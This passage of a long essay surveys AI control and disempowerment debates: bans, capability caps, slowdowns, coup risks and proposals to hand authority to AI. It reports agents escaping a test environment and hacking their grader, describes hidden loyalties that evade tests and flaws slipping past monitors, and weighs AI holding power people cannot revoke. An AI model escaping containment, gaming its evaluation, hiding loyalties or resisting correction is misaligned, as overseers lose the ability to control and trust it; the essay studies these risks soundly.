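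Davidson also tried to make the strongest case against his own view. In his story, people prefer AI that flatters them, so companies sell it, and truthful advisers lose customers because their warnings sound like insults. Leaders tell themselves that nothing is wrong, or that nobody could stop it anyway. He found this story more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely, partly because people need accurate AI for tasks where they can check the results.

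A person can become dependent on an AI adviser even when its advice is good. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models someone who takes advice from an AI. It measures her disempowerment as what she could have achieved alone at the start minus what she can expect to achieve later, both judged by her original goals. Under the model's assumptions, the more influence the AI gains over her, the less she can guarantee herself by ignoring it, even if her goals never change. Good advice raises what she can expect to achieve, so she may be better off overall, but only while the advice stays good.

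Competition alone could therefore take influence from most people, because an employer or government can stop needing them even if every AI follows instructions perfectly. It is much harder to see how competition would disempower the people giving the instructions unless AI misled its owners or leaders refused to hear the truth.

### Would people let it happen?

The most detailed objection concerns people's reactions. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, complains that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it. In their accounts, he says, society slides towards disaster while people look on. He argues that this has rarely happened with disruptive technology and lists several ways society could change course.

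People act on what they believe about a technology as well as on what it does. Depositors who think a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even if bad management was the real cause. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers have more recently gone on strike over AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Jedlička also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on AI, in open conflict with people who have lost their jobs to it.

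Countries will also respond differently. The European Union has stronger worker protections than the United States, and China's Communist Party can control both AI companies and what the public hears about them. Their early choices may be hard to reverse, just as an 1846 law settled the width of Britain's railway tracks. For these reasons, Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be, in Kulveit and colleagues' phrase, "global and permanent".

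Personal relationships with AI could lead people to defend it or resent it. Jedlička cites an experiment in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort while separated from their mothers. People who grow up with such companions might defend AI. Others might resent a machine that watches and directs them, since people often fight to recover a freedom they feel they are losing.

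The gradual accounts miss what Jedlička calls a "social singularity", the point at which the expectation of superintelligence changes society enough to redirect AI. It could come before any technological singularity and even prevent one, so a forecast of disempowerment might fail to come true because it was widely believed.

This is a strong case against any single, smooth path, but it is less reassuring than it might seem. The Luddites lost, and Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. He also grants that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt. Kulveit and colleagues do briefly consider resistance, and they expect AI-run security forces to make it harder.

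Much depends on when people react. In the wage example, workers have the most leverage while their share is still near 60%, but they have lost little by then and may be getting richer. By the time their share is 6%, they have much more reason to strike, but their strikes would do much less damage. Voters would probably step in sooner if AI destroyed many jobs at once than if it made everyone comfortable first. Davidson is more hopeful, and thinks a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and use AI to solve it.

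Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies, including taxes on AI revenue, mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, and AI delegates that represent individual people. They expect outright limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the more companies and countries gain by evading it. Given the national differences Jedlička points to, a cautious country might therefore keep its people in charge, or it might fall so far behind that it gives up its caution.

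### What the evidence can test

The US labour share has long been stable, which gives the thesis no support so far, although Kulveit and colleagues' figures predate the AI agents of 2026. A fall in it wouldn't prove them right, since trade or weaker unions can also lower it. They want statisticians to measure AI's share of output separately from labour and capital, and to track how many major company decisions are made mainly by AI.

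Armed forces face the same difficulty. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control may go unnoticed until people have ceded authority, and that researchers still lack a formal definition of gradual disempowerment.

Counting delegated decisions could also mislead, because people delegate for good reasons. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, treats deferring to AI as disempowering only if it has bad effects, such as a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that aren't really the person's own. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that dependence on AI doesn't necessarily lead to disempowerment either. Christiano told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, that he thought people would no longer be able to reverse the changes once almost everyone doing anything in the world, including AIs, opposed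 going back.

A more direct test would be to ask an office that has delegated a task to AI to do it without AI for a month, and see whether anyone there still can.

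## Can people stay in control of AI smarter than they are?

An office that can still do a task without AI can overrule the AI when it gets the task wrong. Once AI does work that no person could do, people need some other way to stay in charge. People already have some control over experts whose work they can't judge. Patients choose their surgeons, and voters elect ministers who know more economics than they do. But other surgeons can check a surgeon's work, and no surgeon thinks thousands of times as fast as her patients. Nobody has shown that people could control a superintelligence in this way, and most proposals for keeping control try to avoid relying on it.

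### What control requires

Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control. People must be able to set goals and change them later. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby called requisite variety. Finally, the people and machines working for them must have goals compatible with theirs.

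Keeping an office at 20°C takes four things. Someone has to choose the temperature, the thermometer has to work, and the heater has to be strong enough for the coldest day. The staff also have to accept the choice, because the plan fails if half of them prefer 17°C and keep opening the windows.

AI can weaken any of these. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with fake evidence, where judges lose control of their caseload without any AI gaining it. Fortune (2026) reports that experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, and that several teams stopped holding help sessions because AI agents now handle much of that work. The company stressed that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. But people see less of the work that happens between setting those priorities and making those decisions.

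People could never match all the moves open to a superintelligence, but requisite variety still allows them to control it by restricting those moves. A zookeeper who can't outrun a cheetah can still build a fence. But the fence works partly because the cheetah can't persuade him to open the gate, and a superintelligence might be able to.

A ban or a cap would keep AI's actions within people's control. Slower development would give people time to notice and correct mistakes. AI with no goals of its own would have none that conflict with people's goals.

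### Not building it

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, argued in 2025 that governments should forbid AI that is at once autonomous, general and smarter than people. He would allow systems with only one or two of these properties. For example, his proposal would allow a program that predicts protein folding far better than any person can, because it does nothing else and has no plans.

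Aguirre's proposal relies mainly on limiting computing power. Training an advanced model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and large data centres are hard to hide. Governments could therefore license big training runs and forbid any above a fixed size. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties.

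In October 2025 the institute organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. ControlAI's campaign page *Superintelligent AI* also urges prohibition as the way to prevent human extinction.

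The great advantage of a ban is that nobody has to solve alignment first. Governments only have to find large projects and stop them, which they know how to do with other technologies. But every country capable of building superintelligence would have to take part, and development would have to stop before a point that nobody can locate exactly, because a developer can't be sure before a training run how capable the resulting model will be.

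A fixed limit on computing power would also weaken with time. If software becomes three times as efficient each year, after three years a permitted training run can do what once took 27 times the computing power. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered equipment that many ordinary businesses own.

Arms control has worked better for nuclear weapons than for biological ones. Inspectors can measure uranium, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons eighty years after the first bomb. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. Inspectors could track chips much as they track uranium, but they would find it harder to track a better algorithm, which, like a germ, fits in a small laboratory and is easy to copy.

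In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls stopping AI development both infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks it can bring great benefits and that careful developers can make it safe. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed safe AI was possible. His worry about authoritarian states is a strong argument against one country stopping alone, but a ban that held would bind those states too. The disagreement over stopping is therefore largely about whether such a ban could hold, and also about how many of the benefits narrower systems could deliver.

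### Capping it

In a statement of 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed letting AI become smarter than people, but only by a limited margin. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would agree on limits that could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Where the first threshold is set would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do.

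OpenAI wants the cap to cover even AI that shares human values. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the company's warning that a perfectly aligned system could still be beyond our control if it were vastly beyond our understanding. Here OpenAI treats control as worth keeping for its own sake. Keeping control is also a useful precaution, since people who can't understand a system can't confirm that it is aligned.

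Any cap needs a measure of how smart a model is. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. The model reads part of a document and assigns a probability to each possible next word. If it gives the correct word a probability of one in ten every time, its perplexity is 10, the same as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words. A better model gives the correct word a higher probability, so its perplexity is lower. When the probabilities vary, perplexity is one divided by their geometric mean. Probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 for three correct words have a geometric mean of 1/4, so the perplexity is 4.

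Predicting text can take considerable skill, since predicting the last line of a calculation well requires getting the answer right. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, has an advantage over a limit on computing power because it also reflects software improvements that let a developer train a smarter model on the same chips.

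The measure has serious gaps, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although GPT-5.2 came nearly three years later and is far more capable. Most of the progress came from training after pretraining and from teaching models to reason step by step, and a perplexity cap at GPT-4's level would have allowed all of it.

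Scores are also hard to compare between companies. Models read text in chunks called tokens, and each company divides text differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and gives each correct token a probability of 1/4. Another splits it into 50 tokens and gives each correct token a probability of 1/16. The two predict the passage equally well, but their perplexities are 4 and 16. Regulators could correct for this by scoring models per letter instead of per token, but differences in training data would remain. Mowshowitz still finds the measure useful, especially for following one company's models over time.

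A limit "relative to people" raises a further problem, because people are bad at predicting the next token. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models did it better than humans. AI passed people on this measure years ago, so regulators would have to decide separately which score corresponds to a dangerous lead in science or persuasion. The limit also depends on whether "people" means people working with AI. If it does, better AI would raise human ability and so raise the limit on AI.

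Constantin notes that the statement doesn't give a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty for breaking the rules. The education writer Stephen Downes calls OpenAI's proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is a fair description of the text so far, though the company has accepted some disadvantages. It published scores that help competitors judge its progress, and it says it suspended work on its strongest models in September, when an agent escaped from a test environment.

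### Slowing it down

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). The first was that AI had begun to advance much faster by helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

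Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models are worth studying, and he believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He asked companies to give outside evaluators the same access employees have, democracies to coordinate limits on the pace of AI development, and the United States to seek agreement with China.

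His November essay turns this into an outline for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, as well as at release.
- Government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do.
- Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
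- A model that passed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety could not go ahead.

Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. For now Anthropic will wait 14 days, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay has already helped it fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). In Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

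The mathematician Olle Häggström disagrees in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. He now thinks 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50.

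By Häggström's count, the 90-day wait proposed for legislation would gain 360 to 540 days. That is roughly the lower end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei himself says could make a large difference, and 14 days falls far short of it. Fourteen days is also little time to learn anything. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took eleven weeks, which would fit within the 90-day wait.

One advantage of a waiting period is that it slows a fast loop more than a slow one. The table adds a waiting period to the fastest case in Forethought's simple model, where the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months and each later doubling takes about 0.812 times as long as the one before. It assumes that every doubling begins with a wait and that all progress stops during the wait.

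| Wait before each doubling | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 0.9 months | 28 months |
| 14 days | 6.5 months | 1.4 months | 33 months |
| 60 days | 8 months | 2.9 months | 48 months |
| 90 days | 9 months | 3.9 months | 58 months |

With a 90-day wait, no doubling can take less than about three months, so progress can't keep accelerating towards the model's infinite endpoint. In practice the effect would be smaller, because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model. A company could also weaken the effect by releasing fewer AI models with bigger jumps between them, or by labelling its work as safety research. The label would often be partly true, since training that makes an AI model more reliable usually makes it more useful too.

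Häggström's deeper complaint is that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do too. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world must take any chance to delay that, whatever others do. Amodei would presumably reply that Anthropic can influence the rest of the industry only while it is one of the leading companies. The strength of that argument depends on whether other companies follow Anthropic's example, and the 14-day wait is too new to tell whether they will.

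### Building tools without aims of their own

Drexler's narrow AI services could split up even a large project. To plan a railway, for instance, one system could propose routes, rival systems could look for faults in them, and people could choose among the remaining routes. Another system would then order the materials, and no single system would need to have opening the railway as its goal.

Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, proposed a different design in 2025, which he calls Scientist AI. One part would develop theories to explain observations, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system would have no goals in the world and would not act. People could use it for research or as a guard on AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and the action would go ahead only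 if that chance was low enough.

The guard works only if its probability estimates are accurate and its threshold suits the number of actions. If agents take ten million actions a day and the guard allows any action with a risk of harm below one in a million, it could let through up to ten harmful actions a day on average. A stricter threshold would block more useful work, so businesses would be tempted to relax it.

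Programmers can also easily turn a tool into an agent. They can ask a question-answering system which step would best achieve a goal, carry out the answer automatically, and ask again. The resulting system pursues a goal even though none of its parts has one. People would have good reason to build such systems, because an agent that books a trip is worth more to most customers than a tool that recommends one. AI companies already sell agents, so safer designs would have to compete with them unless the law restricted agents. Aguirre's ban and the tool designs therefore complement each other, because the ban would remove the competition and the tools would provide some of the benefits people would otherwise lose.

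The services approach avoids relying on one trustworthy system, but someone still has to understand how the services interact, because ten thousand individually harmless services could together run a company or an army in ways nobody chose.

### Checking work that nobody can follow

All these proposals eventually need people to judge something about AI that is more capable than they are. Even a ban needs experts to decide when it would be safe to lift it. Checking work is often easier than doing it. Anyone can confirm that a key opens a lock without knowing how to cut keys, and proof-checking software can confirm a mathematical proof that no person has followed. But the software can't tell whether the theorem is the one people meant to prove. Most important questions, such as whether a new model is trustworthy, have no such test.

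The volume of AI work also makes it hard to check. Suppose AI agents make 10,000 changes to a company's software each week, ten of which contain a deliberate flaw, and people have time to examine 100 changes chosen at random. They have about a 10% chance of examining any of the flawed ones, and they might not recognise the flaw if they did. Other AI systems could examine every change, but people would then have to trust the checkers. Checkers built separately from the agents would help, as long as the two didn't share blind spots or cooperate. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models were becoming harder to monitor.

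Competition makes this worse, because a developer that checks less can move faster. In *An Alien Mind*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Pachocki as promising that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but warning that it can't solve the problem alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both want shared rules for this reason. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. The evaluators he wants inside each company could show rivals that nobody was breaking the rules, but only in countries that let the evaluators in.

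Interest in capping how smart AI models can be has grown quickly. In October, Newton (2026) reported in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that it was a main topic at The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley attended by AI executives and officials. A cap will be easier to agree to in principle than to keep once a company reaches it and believes that a competitor is about to pass it.

### Whose control would it be?

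Even if AI did exactly what its operators wanted, most people could still lose control to those operators. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that such a coup could happen even in established democracies.

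Plotters, like dictators, have always needed soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse or warn others. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* identifies three ways in which AI that surpasses top experts could remove this obstacle:

- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. A general whose drones obey him doesn't need to persuade any pilots.
- Someone could build hidden loyalties into an AI that appears to serve everyone. If armies and ministries then adopted it, it could turn on them at a chosen moment.
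- A few people could have exclusive access to superhuman help with weapons, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use it to gain power until nobody could stop them.

Hidden loyalties are especially worrying because AIs that do AI research could pass them on to the next generation. Like hidden aims, they are hard to find because a test can reveal them only if it happens to recreate the conditions under which the AI would act on them.

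Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several independent groups. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects and buy critical systems from more than one supplier, so that a plotter would have to corrupt every supplier.

Some of these safeguards conflict with other ways of keeping control. Sharing powerful systems widely makes a coup harder but gives more people the means to cause a disaster. Restricting AI to a few licensed projects makes it easier to monitor but concentrates power in those projects and the officials who supervise them. In a statement on AI futures, OpenAI says it wants a balance in which no small group can dominate everyone else and malicious individuals can't easily harm thousands of people.

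A similar conflict arises within a single system. An AI that always obeys its operator is easy to control, but it would obey an order to overthrow the government. Training it to refuse illegal orders protects the public but gives the operator less control. Developers could train AI to refuse to help with a coup but still accept correction and shutdown. That seems the right combination, though it assumes the AI can tell a coup from a lawful emergency, and soldiers and judges have sometimes disagreed about which one they were facing.

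A coup could also lead to an AI takeover. The plotters would have to rely on AI for work that people would refuse to do, and they couldn't ask many experts to check it without revealing the plot. If the AI had aims of its own, it would be very well placed to keep for itself the power it had won for them.

### What the United States and China have said

The US and Chinese governments now both endorse human control of AI, but in very general terms that don't specify which people would have it. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the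 leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

The military commitment is broader than one from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But being involved in a decision is much weaker than controlling it. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets an AI drew up is involved, but he can't check the list or suggest a better one. By Chin and colleagues' standard, he can intervene but has no real way to sense what is going on.

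More practical steps came in September. The two countries announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The channel could help each side learn that something has gone wrong, but it doesn't limit what either may build. In the United States, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence committed AI companies to developing shared safety standards. Amodei says it also supported placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

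## Should people hand control to an AI they trust?

Supporters of handover think people should one day give lasting authority over humanity's direction to an AI they have good reason to trust. This goes well beyond letting an AI drive a car or keep a company's accounts. The idea is more than twenty years old, but the public quarrel over it began only in autumn 2026.

### What people would want if they knew more

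In 2004 Yudkowsky, who then hoped to build a superintelligence himself, asked what goal it should have. He argued that any moral rules programmers wrote down would contain the mistakes of their time, just as rules from ancient Athens would have permitted slavery. He proposed instead an AI that works out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and acts on that. He called this coherent extrapolated volition.

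Yudkowsky's simplest example is a man called Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one containing a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the AI knows that he wants the diamond and that it is in box B, so it gives him box B. The AI would then extrapolate further, to what Fred would want after years of reflection and discussion with other people. The further it went, the less today's Fred might recognise the result, a gap Yudkowsky called "distance". He also saw that the AI might be unable to predict which of several conclusions Fred would reach, and that Fred's wishes might conflict.

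The AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes and act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agreed and few people strongly objected. Blocking an action would take less agreement than approving one. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting point that people's extrapolated wishes could later replace. He also hoped it would give rival groups less reason to fight over who built the AI first, since the method would produce the same result whoever used it.

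People's extrapolated wishes might conflict, because ignorance is only one cause of disagreement. Two people who know all the facts can still weigh freedom against equality differently. The conclusion someone reaches may also depend on which arguments she hears first.

Even clear wishes can be impossible to combine. For example, after unlimited thought, humanity might split into three equal groups that rank three futures differently.

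| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Wild Earth | Crowded Earth | Virtual worlds |
| Group 2 | Crowded Earth | Virtual worlds | Wild Earth |
| Group 3 | Virtual worlds | Wild Earth | Crowded Earth |

Two-thirds of people prefer a wild Earth to a crowded one, two-thirds prefer a crowded Earth to virtual worlds, and two-thirds prefer virtual worlds to a wild Earth. Whichever future the AI chose, most people would prefer one of the others. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the AI would leave such questions alone, but leaving the Earth as it is also favours some groups over others.

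Zhou (2026) raises a more fundamental objection in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, arguing that nobody has a coherent extrapolated volition to outsource because each person is a coalition of competing wills. That seems right about many questions, but people are rarely divided about whether they want to die of smallpox. Coherent extrapolated volition could therefore guide an AI on preventing plagues but might give it little guidance on humanity's direction, which a handover would leave to the AI. Nobody knows how to compute it either, and Yudkowsky now wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

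### How much would people hand over?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote *AI 2027*, defended handover in his October 2026 essay *Against Against Handover*. He treats government as a service that people may automate as they do other services. His five forms of handover run from a limited guardianship to one he calls "God", in which people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reads him as favouring the "God" form. That form goes further than Yudkowsky's proposal because the AI would follow its own judgement instead of people's extrapolated wishes.

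Other proposals are narrower. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers letting AIs manage outside risks, make strategic decisions and do virtually all the work of building their successors. An essay from Forethought argues for handing control to philosophically reflective AIs because they would be more likely than people to answer important moral questions correctly and less likely to make horrendous moral errors. It suggests giving AIs basic political rights as one way to do this.

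The table compares these proposals with Alexander's "God". The last two columns are inferences from each design.

| Proposal | What the AI would decide | What people would still decide | What people could undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferring to AIs (Redwood Research) | How to build the next AIs and manage the risks | The initial goals, and matters outside AI strategy | Most things, while they can still judge and replace the AIs |
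| Political rights for AIs (Forethought) | Whatever its share of the votes allows | Whatever their own share allows | Anything a mixed majority would reverse |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Questions on which extrapolated wishes agree | The remaining questions | What they would still want to undo on reflection |
| "God" (Alexander) | Everything | What the AI leaves to them | What the AI lets them undo |

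Alexander's comparison with a service works well for administration. Few citizens care whether a person or a program processes their tax returns. But customers can usually change suppliers, and voters decide what they want the service to do. The residents of a block of flats can let a company manage the building because they can dismiss it at their next meeting. If the company controlled the locks, appointed its own successors and couldn't be dismissed, it would no longer work for the residents. "God" resembles a company with that kind of control, though a limited guardianship could resemble one that residents can dismiss.

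### The handover in *AI 2040*

The most detailed plan for a handover is *AI 2040*, from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project. It is a scenario like *AI 2027*, but the group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (July 2026), the plan assumes that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

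Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then find about 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. They set a shared limit on AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause when AIs are about as capable as the greatest human geniuses, and use millions or billions of them to work on alignment and other problems.

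At this stage people don't rely on the AIs' good intentions. The data centres' connections are so slow that an AI would need decades to copy itself out. AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to human monitors. Alexander accepts that these measures wouldn't contain a superintelligence, so under the plan people don't build one yet.

In the scenario Alexander describes, governments give AIs what he calls the sovereignty layer around 2040, once researchers are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned. People keep the policy layer. The American president and the Chinese leader still make everyday decisions, but if someone attempts a coup and orders a nuclear strike for no reason, the AI in charge of the missiles refuses. The AIs start an intelligence explosion soon afterwards. Alexander adds that people should give the AIs until 2100 if they need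 that long to make it safe.

Alexander argues for handing some control to an aligned AI even if the existing controls have worked for years, because agreements between countries decay. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A government that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might be able to start its own intelligence explosion after a little over a decade. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let a small laboratory train a dangerous AI. An aligned AI with the final say over weapons would protect people from one another as these dangers grew.

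Whoever has the final say over the use of force can also decide who governs, so the sovereignty layer matters more than it sounds. If a later Congress voted to take the missiles back, the AI would have to judge whether this was a lawful repeal or the first step in a coup, and nobody could overrule it. An AI with the right values would presumably accept a lawful repeal. But Alexander expects that countries will give their AIs different values, or leave the choice to companies and individuals, and that the AIs will then settle conflicts through bargaining that people can't follow.

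The plan also assumes that America makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they normally would. A commenter on the announcement doubted that politicians would adopt the AI safety community's view of superintelligence by 2028, and asked why the US government wouldn't take over the AI companies. The scenario is therefore more useful as a description of what a careful handover would require than as evidence that governments would manage one.

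### Could anyone be sure enough?

Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish an AI's benevolence. Tests of weaker models can't establish it, for the reasons MIRI gives. Alexander hopes that a decade of research by genius-level AIs could replace today's AI with a more mathematical kind that researchers can prove is aligned. But a proof would show only that the AI met a written definition of "aligned", and that definition might be wrong.

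Redwood Research thinks people should defer to AIs that are only slightly more capable than they need to be to automate safety research and strategy. People could still understand much of what these AIs do. But the AIs would build successors, which would build others, so the AI that ended up with authority might be many generations removed from the one people had checked. If each generation has a 99% chance of passing on the right goals, those goals have about a 90% chance of surviving ten generations and about a 61% chance of surviving fifty. A well-meaning AI might catch a mistake in its successor, but once the goals had changed, later AIs would have little reason to change them back.

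A later parliament can usually repeal a bad law, but a mistaken handover to an AI could lead to lock-in that nobody can reverse. That isn't a reason to wait forever, since human rule has dangers too. Alexander argues that delay reduces the risk from AI but allows more time for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters, and that people will have waited too long once these other risks are as large as the risk from AI.

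Waiting to hand over control stops being worthwhile when another year adds more risk from other causes than it removes from AI. Suppose a handover today would have a 20% chance of ending in disaster, and research halves that chance every five years. The table shows how long people should wait, depending on the yearly risk of some other disaster while they keep control.

| Yearly risk while people keep control | Best time to hand over | Risk from the AI by then |
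|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | After about 12 years | Just under 4% |
| 0.1% | After about 24 years | About 0.7% |

These figures are invented, but they show that the case for an early handover depends heavily on how dangerous human rule is. Making this calculation in practice would also require people to measure the risk from the AI. If Teslo is right that people can't do that, they won't know when they have waited long enough.

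### Who would have to agree?

Teslo also finds it hard to see where most of humanity would consent. She estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and that support is even higher inside AI companies, according to *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026). This is one writer's estimate, and she had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she published her essay. If it is roughly right, handover has substantial support among the people who would carry it out.

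Williams says handing control to AI is extremely unpopular with the general public. That seems likely, but the polls in the news are mostly about other things. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. Someone could oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity bills and have no view on whether an AI should ever govern.

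Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects to the whole project of building AI that replaces people, saying that no one voted for it or would if given the chance. A referendum on handing over control would answer part of this complaint, but the result would bind those who voted against it and everyone born later. Constitutions also bind later generations, but those generations can amend them. Zhou argues that a permanent peace creates permanent losers, who are right to reject their own disempowerment.

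A fixed-term handover, with a vote on renewal, would address consent better. People would still have to trust the AI to step down if it lost and not to use its influence over what they read to win every vote.

Forethought's essay responds to the worry that a handoff would disenfranchise people by arguing that our current path may disenfranchise far more beings, and more seriously, because the future could contain vast numbers of digital minds with no political rights. If digital minds matter morally, that is a reason to care about them, but it doesn't mean the people who would lose power have consented. Giving AIs political rights could also hand them complete control. If each AI had one vote and a company made ten billion copies, AIs would outnumber all living people at the next election.

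### Is self-government worth having for its own sake?

Zhou would object to handing control to an AI even if researchers could verify it and everyone agreed to the handover. He wants a future in which people can perfect themselves, not one in which an AI solves their problems and makes them irrelevant. He already sees a small version of this in slides, videos and emails that all sound like Claude. A friend of his who had never run *Pokémon Blue* asked Claude to improve a computer-assisted speedrun of the game. Within a couple of days the friend had a world record, but had done little to earn it.

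In the happier scenarios, Teslo sees people being kept in comfort but no longer directing their civilisation, and she finds no satisfying account of how they would remain useful to one another. Even an AI that governed wisely might not solve that problem.

Supporters of handover can answer that most people don't govern themselves much now. One vote among 150 million almost never changes an election, and many people live under rulers they can't vote out. A benevolent AI might leave them freer to choose their work, religion and friends than their present governments do. Someone who mainly wants to run her own life might accept an AI that prevented nuclear war and otherwise left her alone. But good results wouldn't make up for losing a say in collective decisions if she values taking part in them, even when her vote makes little difference.

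Zhou goes further and denies that any single force could deserve authority over so many conflicting wills. An AI given full control would have no equal, whereas there are many states, and citizens, courts and rivals can limit them, so his argument need not count against ordinary states as well. His claim that perfect alignment is impossible is a weaker argument against handover, because the AI would only have to do better than people would, and human rulers aren't perfectly aligned either.

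Yudkowsky's proposed AI would follow the wishes people would have if they knew more and thought longer. If they would still want to rule themselves, it would have to give control back. Zhou half hopes for something like this when he imagines that a machine might remember what people wrote and "hand the pen right back". But people would regain control only because the AI had judged that they really wanted it.

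### Are the alternatives more stable?

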